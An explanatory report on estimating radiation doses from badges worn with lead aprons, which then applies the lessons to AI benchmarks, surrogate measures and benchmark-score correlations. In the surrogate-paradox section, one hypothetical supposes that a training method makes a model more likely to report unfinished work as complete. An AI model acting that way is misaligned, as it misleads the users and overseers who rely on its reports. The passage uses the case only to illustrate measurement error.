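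Physicists have proposed many such formulas. The table applies seven of them to the doctor without a thyroid shield, ignoring differences in the exact badge positions used for each. All but the Japanese formula come from Petrucci's review and from *Individual Exposure and Monitoring in Interventional Radiology and Cardiology* (2023), a report by the European Radiation Dosimetry Group (EURADOS).

| Formula | Inside coefficient | Outside coefficient | Estimate | Ratio to true value |
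|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCRP (United States) | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.050 mSv | 0.5 |
| McEwan (New Zealand) | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.086 mSv | 0.8 |
| Niklason, no thyroid shield | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.107 mSv | 1.0 |
| Von Boetticher | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.140 mSv | 1.3 |
| Swiss ordinance | 1 | 0.10 | 0.150 mSv | 1.4 |
| Japanese | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.155 mSv | 1.4 |
| Borasi, no thyroid shield | 1.40 | 0.12 | 0.190 mSv | 1.8 |

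The highest estimate is nearly four times the lowest, although all seven use the same two readings. Niklason's formula is exact here because it has the same structure as the example. It uses the inside reading as the whole-body dose, then adds 6% of the amount by which the outside reading is higher.

The formula of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), an American advisory body, gives the lowest estimate. NCRP's 1995 report, *Use of Personal Monitors to Estimate Effective Dose Equivalent and Effective Dose*, starts from the observation that badges significantly overestimate effective dose when shielding covers part of the body. The formula's coefficients add up to only 0.525, so if the doctor forgot her apron and both badges read 1 mSv, it would give an effective dose of about 0.5 mSv. That estimate is less wrong than it seems, because for soft X-rays Hp(10)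 can be about double the effective dose even without an apron.

### Tests against phantoms

Researchers test a formula by comparing its result with a better estimate of effective dose. They usually get that estimate from a phantom, a dummy made of tissue-like material with small detectors where the organs would be. They put an apron on the phantom, place it beside a block that stands in for the patient, and switch on the X-rays.

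NCRP's formula comes from an experiment of this kind, with three tube voltages, two aprons and the tube either above or below the table. Petrucci calculates that the formula gives between 1.05 and 2.03 times the effective dose across these conditions. The formula's developers had fitted it to the same data, so this range is weak evidence that it is safe and accurate elsewhere. Petrucci also considers the effective doses from that experiment too low, partly because the phantom had no arms or legs. For the pattern of doses at one of the Dutch hospitals, the NCRP formula is equivalent to dividing the collar reading by 33, Niklason's by 14 and Borasi's by 6. A collar reading of 10 mSv would therefore mean an effective dose of 0.3, 0.7 or 1.7 mSv, depending on the formula.

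The same experiment shows how inaccurate a single badge can be. The collar badge read between 21 and 72 times the effective dose. The badge under the apron read too high by a factor of up to 1.7 at 110 kV with the thinner apron, but too low by a factor of 6.7 at 70 kV with the thicker apron and the tube above the table. Voltage can vary within a single operation, so a hospital can't simply look up the right correction.

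Later tests also found that most formulas overestimate effective dose. D'Errico (2008), in *Comparison of double dosimetry algorithms for estimating the effective dose*, reports this result from phantom measurements and computer simulations, though the least conservative formulas risked underestimating the dose. Campi, Garlati and Tambussi (2018), in *Experimental validation of algorithms used to estimate effective dose*, exposed a phantom in eight arrangements typical of such operations and also found most formulas overly conservative. They concluded that high precision was impossible because too many factors affect the result. According to EURADOS, which cites a 2019 account of this experiment, the formulas of McEwan, von Boetticher and the Swiss ordinance performed best.

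Bacchim Neto, Alves and colleagues (2017), in *Efficiency of personal dosimetry methods in vascular interventional radiology*, came to a different conclusion. They attached detectors to seven Brazilian physicians during 50 operations, then used a phantom to work out how much of the dose outside the apron reached each of 24 organs and tissues. Brazil's rule, which estimates effective dose as a tenth of the reading outside the apron, gave overestimates of about 100% with the badge on the chest and 200% with it on the abdomen. Estimates from NCRP's formula were within a few per cent of the effective dose on average.

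This result is weaker evidence for two badges than it seems. Bacchim Neto and colleagues assumed that doses under the apron were 5% of the doses outside instead of measuring them, so the "second badge" added no information. All the physicians also wore thyroid shields, and NCRP's formula is meant for people without one. A thyroid shield lowers the true effective dose, bringing it closer to the formula's estimates, which otherwise tend to be too low. This may be why the formula did well here and poorly in Petrucci's comparison.

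### What two badges add in routine use

EURADOS collected 12,756 pairs of routine readings from services in Greece, Serbia, Spain, Switzerland and the Czech Republic, where staff wear one badge over the apron and one under it. 85% of the badges under the apron recorded less than 0.2 mSv for the month, compared with only 16% of those over it. When the badge under the apron read 0.0 mSv, the one over it read between 0.1 and 18.6 mSv, with a median of 0.5 mSv.

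EURADOS averaged the results of three formulas to get a reference value and compared single-badge readings with it. When the inside badge read no more than 1.6 mSv a month, either badge alone came close to the reference, with the outside reading divided by ten. At 1.6 mSv a month, a worker would reach about 19 mSv in a year, just under the European annual limit of 20 mSv. EURADOS concludes that a second badge doesn't significantly improve the estimate except for workers who might approach the limit.

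Ortiz Lopez and colleagues, by contrast, call two badges the best available way to estimate effective dose. The EURADOS comparison can't show whether they are right, because an average of formulas is not a measured effective dose, and methods can agree and all be wrong. For most staff, though, the practical difference is small. With a median outside reading of 0.5 mSv and zero inside, the three formulas give between 0.025 and 0.05 mSv for the month. In the extreme case of 18.6 mSv outside and zero inside, they average about 1.5 mSv, which a service that issued only inside badges would miss. The second badge is therefore most useful for finding the few people with high doses outside the apron. The inside badge also helps check that the doctor wore an apron.

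Even a carefully worn badge has errors that no formula removes. EURADOS's simulations suggest that moving a badge worn over the apron to another spot on the chest changes its reading by 30% to 40%. Lead behind the badge scatters back less radiation than a body does, which shifted the response of ordinary badges by 15% to 38% in laboratory tests. Staff can also mix up their badges. If the doctor in the example swapped hers, the Japanese formula would give 0.90 mSv, more than eight times her effective dose.

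National rules vary as much as the formulas. In a EURADOS survey of regulators in 26 countries in 2017 and 2018, seven required one badge under the apron, three required one over it, three required both, and 13 required one under it and a second only in certain conditions. Only five countries had an officially approved formula. As a result, two doctors with identical exposures can have very different doses on record. Behr-Meenen, von Boetticher and colleagues questioned 104 staff in eight German clinics for *Radiation Protection in Interventional Radiology/Cardiology* (2021) and found that none normally wore a second badge over the apron.

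### Why the eye and the skin have their own limits

Effective dose covers cancer and heritable disease, but radiation can also cloud the lens of the eye. The lens is not on ICRP's list of weighted tissues, so its dose does not count toward effective dose, and ICRP limits it separately. In 2011 ICRP cut the recommended limit from 150 mSv a year to 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year, after evidence that cataracts form at lower doses than experts had thought. The European Union adopted the new limit. The US limit is still 150 mSv a year, according to *Occupational Protection in Interventional Radiology* (Miller, Vano and colleagues, 2026), a guideline from the European and American professional societies.

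Under the old limit, employers rarely measured eye doses because they assumed that anyone who stayed below 20 mSv of effective dose would also stay below 150 mSv at the eye. Now that both limits are 20 mSv, this assumption no longer holds for people who wear aprons. By a common rule, the lens dose is 0.75 times the collar reading. The doctor in the example would reach the eye limit when her collar badge had recorded about 27 mSv. Her effective dose would then be only 2.9 mSv, a seventh of its limit.

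The gap is even larger in measured doses. *Occupational Radiation Dose to Eye Lenses in CT-Guided Interventions Using MDCT-Fluoroscopy* (Inaba, Hitachi and colleagues, 2021) reports doses to physicians during 232 CT-guided biopsies. The average dose per biopsy was 39.1 microsieverts (µSv, thousandths of a millisievert) at the eye and 23.1 µSv at the neck. The average effective dose, estimated with the Japanese formula, was 2.2 µSv. At those rates a physician would reach the eye limit after about 510 biopsies, with an effective dose of 1.1 mSv. The physicians used no lead glasses or lead screens, either of which would have lowered the eye dose.

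The 0.75 rule can underestimate the eye dose. With the same figures, three quarters of the neck dose is 17 µSv, less than half of what the eye received. The rule comes from ordinary X-ray imaging, where EURADOS describes it as conservative, but a CT scanner scatters radiation in a different pattern. A small detector beside the more exposed eye, calibrated for Hp(3), the dose 3 mm deep, is more reliable. EURADOS highly recommends one when the badge over the apron reads more than 0.5 mSv a month. This detector can also underestimate the dose if the doctor wears a lead face mask, because the mask may shield the detector much better than the lens of the eye.

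Ortiz Lopez and colleagues cite examinations of volunteers at cardiology congresses that found lens clouding typical of radiation injury in 40% to 50% of those who perform these operations, compared with about 10% of unexposed people. Doctors worried about their eyes may have been more likely to volunteer, so the true rate could be lower.

Effective dose can hide harm to the skin because it uses the average skin dose over the whole body, with a weight of 0.01. Burns depend on the dose to one spot, so the limit is 500 mSv a year to the most exposed square centimetre. An adult has roughly 18,000 square centimetres of skin. If one of them received 500 mSv and the rest nothing, the average would be 0.03 mSv and effective dose would rise by only 0.0003 mSv. Miller and colleagues warn that a doctor who keeps her hands in a CT beam can reach the annual limit for the hands in fewer than ten procedures.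 A badge on the trunk would not detect this exposure. A ring detector that measures Hp(0.07) would, but a detector on the wrist might read too low because the dose changes sharply across the hand.

### Unworn badges

All these formulas depend on the doctor having worn her badges. In an international survey cited by Ortiz Lopez and colleagues, 76% of cardiologists who perform these operations said they always wore a badge, and 45% said they wore two. People tend to overstate how well they follow rules, so the true figures may be lower.

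*The Effect of Pre-Operative Verbal Confirmation for Interventional Radiology Physicians* (Matsuzaki, Moritake and colleagues, 2022) describes a study at a 214-bed Japanese hospital. Between April and August 2017, a radiological technologist recorded what 14 physicians were wearing in 340 procedures. From October to February, the technologist also asked them before each of 321 procedures whether they were wearing their badges and protective equipment, and encouraged them to put on whatever was missing.

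| | Before reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Main badge, under the apron | 47% | 97% |
| Additional badge, over the apron | 30% | 65% |
| Lead apron | 100% | 100% |
| Lead glasses | 37% | 97% |
| Thyroid shield | 52% | 97% |
| Recorded effective dose per minute of X-ray imaging | 2.3 µSv | 7.3 µSv |
| Recorded eye dose per minute of X-ray imaging | 3.7 µSv | 28.7 µSv |

The physicians' recorded doses rose even though they were better protected, partly because badges now recorded exposures they had previously missed. Four of the physicians also switched from one badge to two during the study, which changed the dose calculation. If an apron stops 90% of the radiation, the switch alone doubles the estimated effective dose and multiplies the estimated eye dose by ten.

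The two effects can be roughly separated using the published averages. The average for the four who switched rose from 3.8 to 16.9 µSv a minute, which accounts for about three quarters of the total rise in effective dose. The other ten therefore averaged roughly 1.7 µSv a minute before the reminders and 3.5 after. This doubling in recorded dose is about what one would expect if they had worn their badges half the time before the reminders. The study covered one hospital and had no comparison group, and the technologist made no checks at night, so these numbers are only a guide.

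When a worker leaves a badge off, the recorded dose can be too low by any amount, but never too high. A conservative proxy may encourage people to do this. Petrucci notes that if a hospital treats the reading over the apron as effective dose, doctors may have to limit their work unnecessarily or may avoid monitoring altogether. The doctor in the example would appear to reach 20 mSv when her effective dose was only about 2 mSv, so she would have a reason not to wear her badge.

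Ortiz Lopez and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to investigate unusually low readings as well as high ones. A hospital can compare the reading from a doctor's badge with that from a detector on the X-ray machine, which records scattered radiation near the patient. Instead of badges, a European project called PODIUM used cameras to track where staff stood and software to calculate their doses from a simulated map of the radiation in the room. Researchers have tried this in hospitals during real operations, but only as feasibility tests.

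### From badge readings to cancer risk

An overestimated dose makes radiation look less dangerous than it is, so epidemiologists can't treat the overestimate as a safety margin. They have to convert badge readings into the dose each organ received.

INWORKS, the long-running study of French, British and American nuclear workers, makes this conversion using assumptions about the energy and direction of the radiation at work. These corrections should be modest for nuclear workers. For gamma rays that arrive from the front, using uncorrected badge readings would make the estimated risk per unit of dose only about 14% too low. Direction matters somewhat more. For the same air kerma from caesium-137, effective dose is 31% lower when radiation arrives equally from all sides than when it arrives from the front, though a chest badge also reads less, which partly offsets the difference. If INWORKS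 had overestimated every organ dose by 25%, the true increase in the death rate from solid cancers would be 65% per gray instead of 52%, still well inside the published confidence interval.

For people in aprons, the corrections are far larger. In the phantom that Bacchim Neto and colleagues used, the lungs received about 2% of the dose measured over the apron at the chest, and the breasts about 5%. The brain received 15% of the dose measured at the head. An epidemiologist would therefore have to divide these readings by about 50 for the lungs, 20 for the breasts and 7 for the brain. Knowing where people wore their badges is just as important. If an apron lets through 5% of the radiation, mistaking a reading taken under the apron for one taken over it causes a 20-fold error.

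Unworn badges bias the result in the other direction. If everyone wore a badge half the time, recorded doses would be half the true ones and the risk per unit of dose would appear twice as high. But habits vary, and before the reminders, physicians in the Japanese study wore the main badge anywhere from never to always. If such differences are random, people with high and low true doses can have the same recorded dose, which usually makes the relation between dose and cancer look weaker than it is. If the busiest doctors are the most likely to leave their badges off, the relation could be distorted in either direction.

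Miller and colleagues report that large studies of radiation workers, including medical staff, have found modest links between badge-based doses and deaths from solid cancers, including breast and lung cancer, but no clear link with brain tumours or thyroid cancer. The brain and an unshielded thyroid are among the organs whose doses are least accurately represented by a badge worn under a lead apron. The studies may have found no clear link because the risk is small or because the recorded doses are too inaccurate to reveal it.

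## What the uniformity assumption would mean for AI systems

Hp(10) can stand in for effective dose when every organ receives about the same dose. The equivalent in AI would be a system equally good at everything, so that its score on any one test would show how well it does everything else. Real AI systems are better at some tasks than others, and a simple model of ability shows how much error this causes.

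### A weighted sum of abilities

Suppose a job draws on several abilities, such as programming, planning and noticing one's own mistakes. Let a_k be an AI model's level in ability k, on a scale from 0 to 100, and w_k the share of the job that depends on it, with the shares adding up to 1. The target quantity, how well the model can do the job, is then

T = Σ_k w_k × a_k

This has the same form as effective dose. If all the abilities are at the same level, T equals that level regardless of the weights, as in a uniform exposure. An evaluator could then use the cheapest test available and wouldn't need to know what the job involved.

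A more realistic version splits each ability into two parts:

a_k = g + s_k

Here g is a general factor, which raises or lowers all of a model's abilities together. The specific remainder, s_k, is positive where the model is better than its general level and negative where it is worse. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor for human intelligence in 1904, and researchers have fitted related models to language models since 2023, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

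A benchmark also draws on a mix of abilities, with its own weights v_k that add up to 1. If P is the benchmark score, its error as an estimate of the target is

P − T = Σ_k (v_k − w_k) × s_k

The general factor cancels out, so the error comes entirely from the specific remainders. The error is zero if the remainders are zero, which is the uniform case, or if the benchmark draws on abilities in the same proportions as the job does. An evaluator can't make a model's abilities more even but can choose a more representative test, which usually costs more.

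The remainders matter most when models are close together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Suppose each ability varies across models with a standard deviation of 10 points, three quarters of this variance is general, and the remainders are independent. The remainders then have a standard deviation of 5 points, and estimating a model's level in one ability from its level in another will typically be off by about 7 points.

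An error of 7 points is tolerable when comparing a weak model with a strong one, but a buyer or regulator usually compares the leading models, whose general levels are similar. If those levels have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the correlation between two abilities falls from 0.75 to 0.26, even though the remainders are the same size. A test that is a good proxy across all models can therefore be a poor one for comparing the leading models.

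### Two models with the same average

These invented scores show what an average can hide:

| Ability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 75 | 65 |
| Mathematics | 75 | 65 |
| Programming | 75 | 65 |
| Following instructions | 75 | 65 |
| Recovering from errors | 50 | 90 |
| Average | 70 | 70 |

Suppose an employer wants an agent to work unattended for hours, and the only ability that matters is recovering from errors. The average score overstates this ability by 20 points for model A and understates it by 20 points for model B, so the models look equal when model B is better by 40. A test of any other single ability would be more misleading, because it would put model A ahead by 10 points.

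If the employer gives error recovery a weight of w and divides the rest equally among the other four abilities, model A leads model B by 10 − 50w points. Model B is the better choice whenever w is above 0.2. At a weight of 0.6, model A's level for the job is 60 and model B's is 80. ICRP sets one list of tissue weights for everyone, but each job needs its own ability weights, which employers seldom know.

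### Tasks in which every step must succeed

In a weighted sum, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. This form suits radiation because, under the linear model, each organ adds its own small risk to the total. It doesn't suit a task in which one failed step ruins the result. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of completing it is the product of the ten chances:

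| Chance of success at each step | Average | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.35 |
| Nine at 0.99, one at 0.1 | 0.901 | 0.09 |
| Nine at 0.99, one at 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.82 |

The first two rows have almost the same average, but the even model completes the task nearly four times as often. For any given average, the product is highest when all the steps have equal success rates. Raising the average to the tenth power therefore predicts the success rate correctly for an even model and overestimates it for any other.

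The last two rows differ in only one step. Fixing the weakness in that step raises the average by 8 points but the success rate from 9% to 82%. A model could therefore go from useless to useful for its users while its average test score rises only modestly.

The error has the opposite sign when one success is enough. Suppose an attacker has ten ways to break into a computer system and can use a model to try them all. If each has a 0.1 chance of working, the attacker succeeds 65% of the time. If one has a 0.91 chance and the other nine have a 0.01 chance each, the average is still 0.1, but the attacker succeeds 92% of the time. An average score can therefore overstate how reliable an uneven model is at long tasks and understate how much it would help an attacker.

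These figures depend on the steps being independent, which they seldom are. An agent that notices a mistake can go back and correct it. Failures also tend to cluster in the hardest tasks, which makes the overall success rate higher than the product of the per-step rates.

### Prentice's criterion

Medical statisticians have studied proxies closely because clinical trials depend on them. A trial that waits for patients to die can take many years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, argued that a measure must do more than correlate with the outcome to serve as a surrogate for it. A test of whether treatments affect the measure differently must also be a valid test of whether they affect the true outcome differently.

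His main condition is

λ_T(t; S(t), x) = λ_T(t; S(t))

Here λ_T is the rate at which the outcome, such as death, occurs at time t. S(t) is the history of the surrogate up to that time, and x is the treatment. The equation means that once we know a patient's surrogate history, learning which treatment she received doesn't change her expected death rate. The surrogate must also help predict the outcome, and changes in it must not cancel out in their effect on average risk.

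A measure can therefore be valid for some treatments but not others. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol.

Even a measure that seems closely tied to the outcome can fail. Prentice considers using diagnoses of advanced breast cancer to judge whether screening programmes prevent deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out rarely kill, but strict enough that screened and unscreened women diagnosed with advanced cancer face the same risk of dying. Broadening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

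For AI, the training method takes the place of the treatment. A benchmark meets Prentice's condition if models with the same score do equally well at real work, however their developers trained them. The average in the earlier example would fail this condition if one training method tended to produce models like A and another tended to produce models like B. An evaluator could check by predicting success at real work from the score, then seeing whether adding the training method improves the prediction. Prentice proposes a similar check for screening. Validating a benchmark this way requires the more expensive step of measuring real work for some models trained by each method.

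Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding many measures that would qualify. In one large trial, an intervention improved people's blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol, but apparently without the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. Later critics added that a surrogate can meet his criteria even when there is no causal link between the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome. As *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains, the criteria don't account for factors that influence both the surrogate and the outcome.

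### The surrogate paradox

A proxy can also indicate the wrong direction of change. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, showed that a treatment can make an outcome worse even though it improves a surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome. They called this the surrogate paradox and showed that it can occur even with surrogates that meet the criteria earlier statisticians had proposed.

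*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives an example from heart medicine. Patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart disease, and a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats was approved. Later trials found that it significantly increased deaths from heart disease.

One cause of the paradox is an effect that bypasses the surrogate. Suppose a new training method raises a model's test score by 10 points, and each point normally improves its performance at real work by 0.8 points, for an expected gain of 8 points. If the training also makes the model more likely to report unfinished work as complete, and this lowers that performance by 12 points, the model ends up 4 points worse at real work.

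The paradox can also arise without any such side effect, because effects can differ between groups in ways that an average doesn't show. Suppose a drug raises a surrogate by one unit in 60% of patients and lowers it by one unit in the other 40%, an average change of +0.2. Suppose also that each unit of increase in the surrogate worsens the outcome by one unit in the larger group and improves it by two units in the smaller, an average effect of +0.2. The drug then makes the outcome worse by one unit in the larger group and by two in the smaller, an average change of −1.4.

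*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together exclude the paradox. Translated to a benchmark and a new training method, they are:

- Models with higher scores tend to do better at real work, under both the old training method and the new one.
- The new method shifts the whole distribution of scores upward, or at least doesn't lower any part of it.
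- At any given score, models trained by the new method do at least as well at real work as those trained by the old.

Test scores alone are enough to check the second condition, but the other two require measurements of real work. A developer violates the third condition by training a model to do well on the test.

### When training changes

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that a surrogate can predict how long patients will live even when a treatment's effect on the surrogate doesn't predict its effect on survival. Something similar can happen with AI models. Existing models trained with more computation and better data tend to be better at many things, so scores on unrelated tests rise together. But this correlation describes models produced by past training methods. If a developer improves one ability and leaves the rest alone, the correlation no longer helps predict the other abilities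 from the improved score.

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) built a proxy that depends on such correlations. They took 14 models with known scores on four agentic benchmarks. For each benchmark, they selected the 100 items from 19 cheaper tests that best predicted the models' scores, then fitted a regression that estimates the score from a weighted sum of the item results. To test the method, they left out one model at a time and predicted its score using the other 13. The predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average, at less than 1% of the cost of running the full benchmarks.

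The software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses only text, yet 65 of the 100 items selected to predict scores on it require understanding images. Song and colleagues explain that the visual items separated the leading models most sharply, while nearly all the models could already do the simpler programming items. The visual items work as a proxy because, among these 14 models, those that were better with images also happened to be better at fixing software. If a developer stopped training a model on images, the model's predicted programming score would probably fall even if it could program as well as before.

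Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors may grow when a new model differs substantially in design or training from the 14 models, and they recommend refreshing the set periodically. Users with an unusual new model will therefore have the least reason to trust a prediction, even though they need one most.

### Correcting many cheap measurements with a few costly ones

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a way to use a biased proxy safely. An evaluator applies the cheap measurement to a large sample and both measurements to a small one. The small sample shows how far off the cheap measurement is on average, and the evaluator subtracts that error from the result for the large sample:

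estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X̃_i) − (1/n) Σ (f(X_i) − Y_i)

Here f is the easy measurement, Y is the difficult one, and N and n are the sizes of the large and small samples. The tilde marks cases from the large sample.

Suppose an automatic grader marks 10,000 of a model's answers and accepts 72% of them. Experts and the grader then both mark another 200 answers of the same kind. The grader accepts 74% of these and the experts accept 66%, so the grader's acceptance rate is 8 points too high. Subtracting 8 points from 72% gives a corrected estimate of 64%.

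The uncertainty depends mostly on how consistent the grader's errors are. If the grader wrongly accepted 20 of the 200 answers and wrongly rejected 4, the results are:

| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, 10,000 answers | 72% | 71.1% to 72.9% |
| Experts alone, 200 answers | 66% | 59.4% to 72.6% |
| Both combined | 64% | 59.2% to 68.8% |

The grader alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't account for the grader's bias. Without the grader, experts would have to mark about 380 answers instead of 200 to match the combined interval.

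In the original method, a poor grader could make the result less certain than it would be with the experts' marks alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the grader's marks an adjustable weight, which falls towards zero if they contain little information. With the best weight, the share of expert marks saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the grader's marks and the experts', provided the grader marks a much larger sample than the experts do. A correlation of 0.5 saves about 25% of the expert marks, and 0.9 saves about 81%.

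Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the approach by estimating the difference in quality between pairs of machine translation systems, using data in which people had already scored every translation. Intervals meant to contain the true difference 95% of the time did so only about 30% of the time when they came from one automatic grader alone. After correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone. The standard significance test could still produce too many false positives when the human sample was small.

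The savings are limited for the newest models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that when an AI grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, this kind of correction can at most halve the number of expert marks needed. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when a leading model graded much weaker ones.

They also showed that an uncorrected grader can reverse a ranking. Suppose a grader has the right answer to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Two models both get those 80 right, and they get 5 and 15 of the others right, so their true scores are 85 and 95. On the other 20 questions, the grader marks right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right. Each of those questions that a model gets right therefore lowers its score by a point, and the grader gives the models 95 and 85.

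Prediction-powered inference, in its basic form, assumes that both samples come from the same population. An evaluator who applied last year's 8-point correction to a new model would make the same mistake as a hospital that kept dividing collar readings by ten after buying better aprons. The method also corrects a proxy only towards what the experts measured. If experts mark short test answers, the result is a better estimate of the test score but may still be a poor estimate of how the model would perform in an office.

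### Where the comparison with radiation breaks down

Conversion coefficients for radiation come from known physics. Photons from caesium-137 will scatter in tissue next year as they do today, so a coefficient calculated in 2010 is still valid. The weights used by Song and colleagues instead come from regression on 14 models. With 100 items and only 13 models in each round of fitting, many sets of weights would fit the data equally well, so the method needs extra constraints to choose among them. The weights also become outdated as developers change how they train models, sometimes in response to the benchmarks.

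The direction of error is also less predictable for test scores than for Hp(10). ICRP intends Hp(10) to err high, and physicists can calculate where it doesn't. Test scores aren't designed to err in either direction, and can be too low because of weak elicitation or too high because of training to the test. The safer direction also depends on how the score is used. An employer deciding whether to rely on a model would prefer a score that errs low, while a regulator asking whether the model is dangerous would prefer one that errs high.

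A dose of 10 mSv is twice a dose of 5 mSv, but a model that answers 60% of a test's questions correctly isn't twice as capable as one that answers 30%, because the scores depend on how hard the questions are. The weighted sums in this section count a point in programming the same as a point in mathematics, though nobody has shown that such points are comparable.

The biggest difference is that capability has no risk coefficient linking it to harm, whereas regulators of radiation can at least debate ICRP's. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes the first version of the AI company Anthropic's safety policy as a way to infer catastrophic risk, which can't be observed, from indicators such as a model's capabilities and the results of attempts to misuse it. The policy defined a catastrophe by examples such as thousands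 of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and she found no rigorous justification for that threshold.

Kasirzadeh also points out that several models, each below a risk threshold, might exceed it together, for example if an attacker uses a different one for each part of a plan. The risks of two AI models cannot be added together the way effective doses from two radiation sources can.

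## Correlations among test scores across AI models

A cheap test can mislead more when AI models' specific strengths and weaknesses are large relative to the differences in their general ability. Public tables of benchmark scores give some idea of the relative sizes, because developers run many of the same tests on their models. Scores on different tests correlate closely enough that statistical programs can estimate missing ones, typically to within about five points. It is much harder to tell whether the scores would still correlate if developers trained their models differently.

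### Studies of a general factor

Researchers often start with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across models, then the one that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. If the first sum accounts for nearly all the variation, one number per model is enough to reproduce most of the scores.

Early studies disagreed about how many factors underlie AI models' test scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) cites two examples. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found a single factor that explained 85% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. The *ADELE technical blog* links such disagreements to the range of tests. Psychologists spent decades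 making their tests broad enough to cover most aspects of human intelligence, and AI may need a different set of tests.

The research organisation Epoch AI ran the same kind of analysis on newer benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, and found that the first component captures only about half the variation. Part of the difference from 85% probably comes from the choice of models, since a general factor accounts for more of the variation when a table mixes weak models with leading ones.

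### The effect of release dates

Rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the models. It is 1 if both put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median of 0.73 across pairs of tests. The median is 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. Scores on a coding test therefore predict the order on a mathematics test almost as well as scores on another mathematics test do.

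Much of this agreement could come from release dates, since newer models tend to beat older ones on almost any test. Suppose scores on two tests each have a correlation of 0.85 with release date, but among models released on the same day, a high score on one test doesn't predict a high score on the other. The correlation between the two tests would still be 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72, almost exactly the median of 0.73 that Epoch found. This doesn't prove that release dates explain the agreement, but the median alone can't rule it out.

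Epoch AI warns of this problem. Some of its data cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. The benchmark Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024. Over such a short period, tests are more likely to rank models differently.

The correlations might not persist if training methods changed, depending on what causes them. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

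There is some evidence for each. After removing the general component, Epoch found a second, with high weights on tests of office work and computer use and negative weights on video, visual reasoning and very hard mathematics. The five models at the high end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 was at the other end. The component was barely larger than expected from random data, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents. If improving one ability improved all the others equally, this focus shouldn't have left Claude behind in mathematics.

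Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that AI systems have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have trained them on. They also write large programs nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Skills therefore carry over to some unfamiliar tasks, but the article lists the reason test scores correlate as an open question.

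### How BenchPress fills in missing scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos at Microsoft built BenchPress to predict unreported scores. They collected results from release announcements, technical reports and leaderboards. Whenever a document compared a model with others, they looked up those models too, until they found no new ones. The resulting table had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6% of its cells contained a score. They merged near-duplicates, then kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. As of May 2026, this left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which filled 23.3% of the smaller table.

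The number of factors was chosen by hiding some of the known scores and predicting them with different numbers of factors. Two factors gave the lowest error. In blocks of the table with no missing scores, two factors also explained more than 90% of the variation. This second result is weaker than it seems because the blocks were small. One had 13 benchmarks but only six models. Once the average score on each benchmark is subtracted, six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so two factors would explain at least 40% of the variation in that block even if the scores were random.

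The larger factor tracks general capability. All 133 benchmarks have positive weights on it, and it ranks the models in nearly the same order as their average scores. The smaller factor separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web research. Several Claude models are at one end, as in Epoch's analysis, and GPT-5.4 is near the other. The two analyses disagree about agentic tasks, which Epoch's analysis put at the Claude end, so it isn't clear which abilities the smaller factor represents.

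BenchPress makes its predictions in four steps:

1. It converts each percentage score s to log(s / (100 − s)). A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. This spreads out the scores near 0 and 100, where a few points can mean a large difference in ability.
2. It rescales each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. It fits a formula to the known scores and uses it to calculate the missing ones.
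4. It reverses the first two steps to turn the results back into percentages.

The formula for model m on benchmark b is

x̂_mb = μ + a_m + c_b + u_m1 × v_b1 + u_m2 × v_b2

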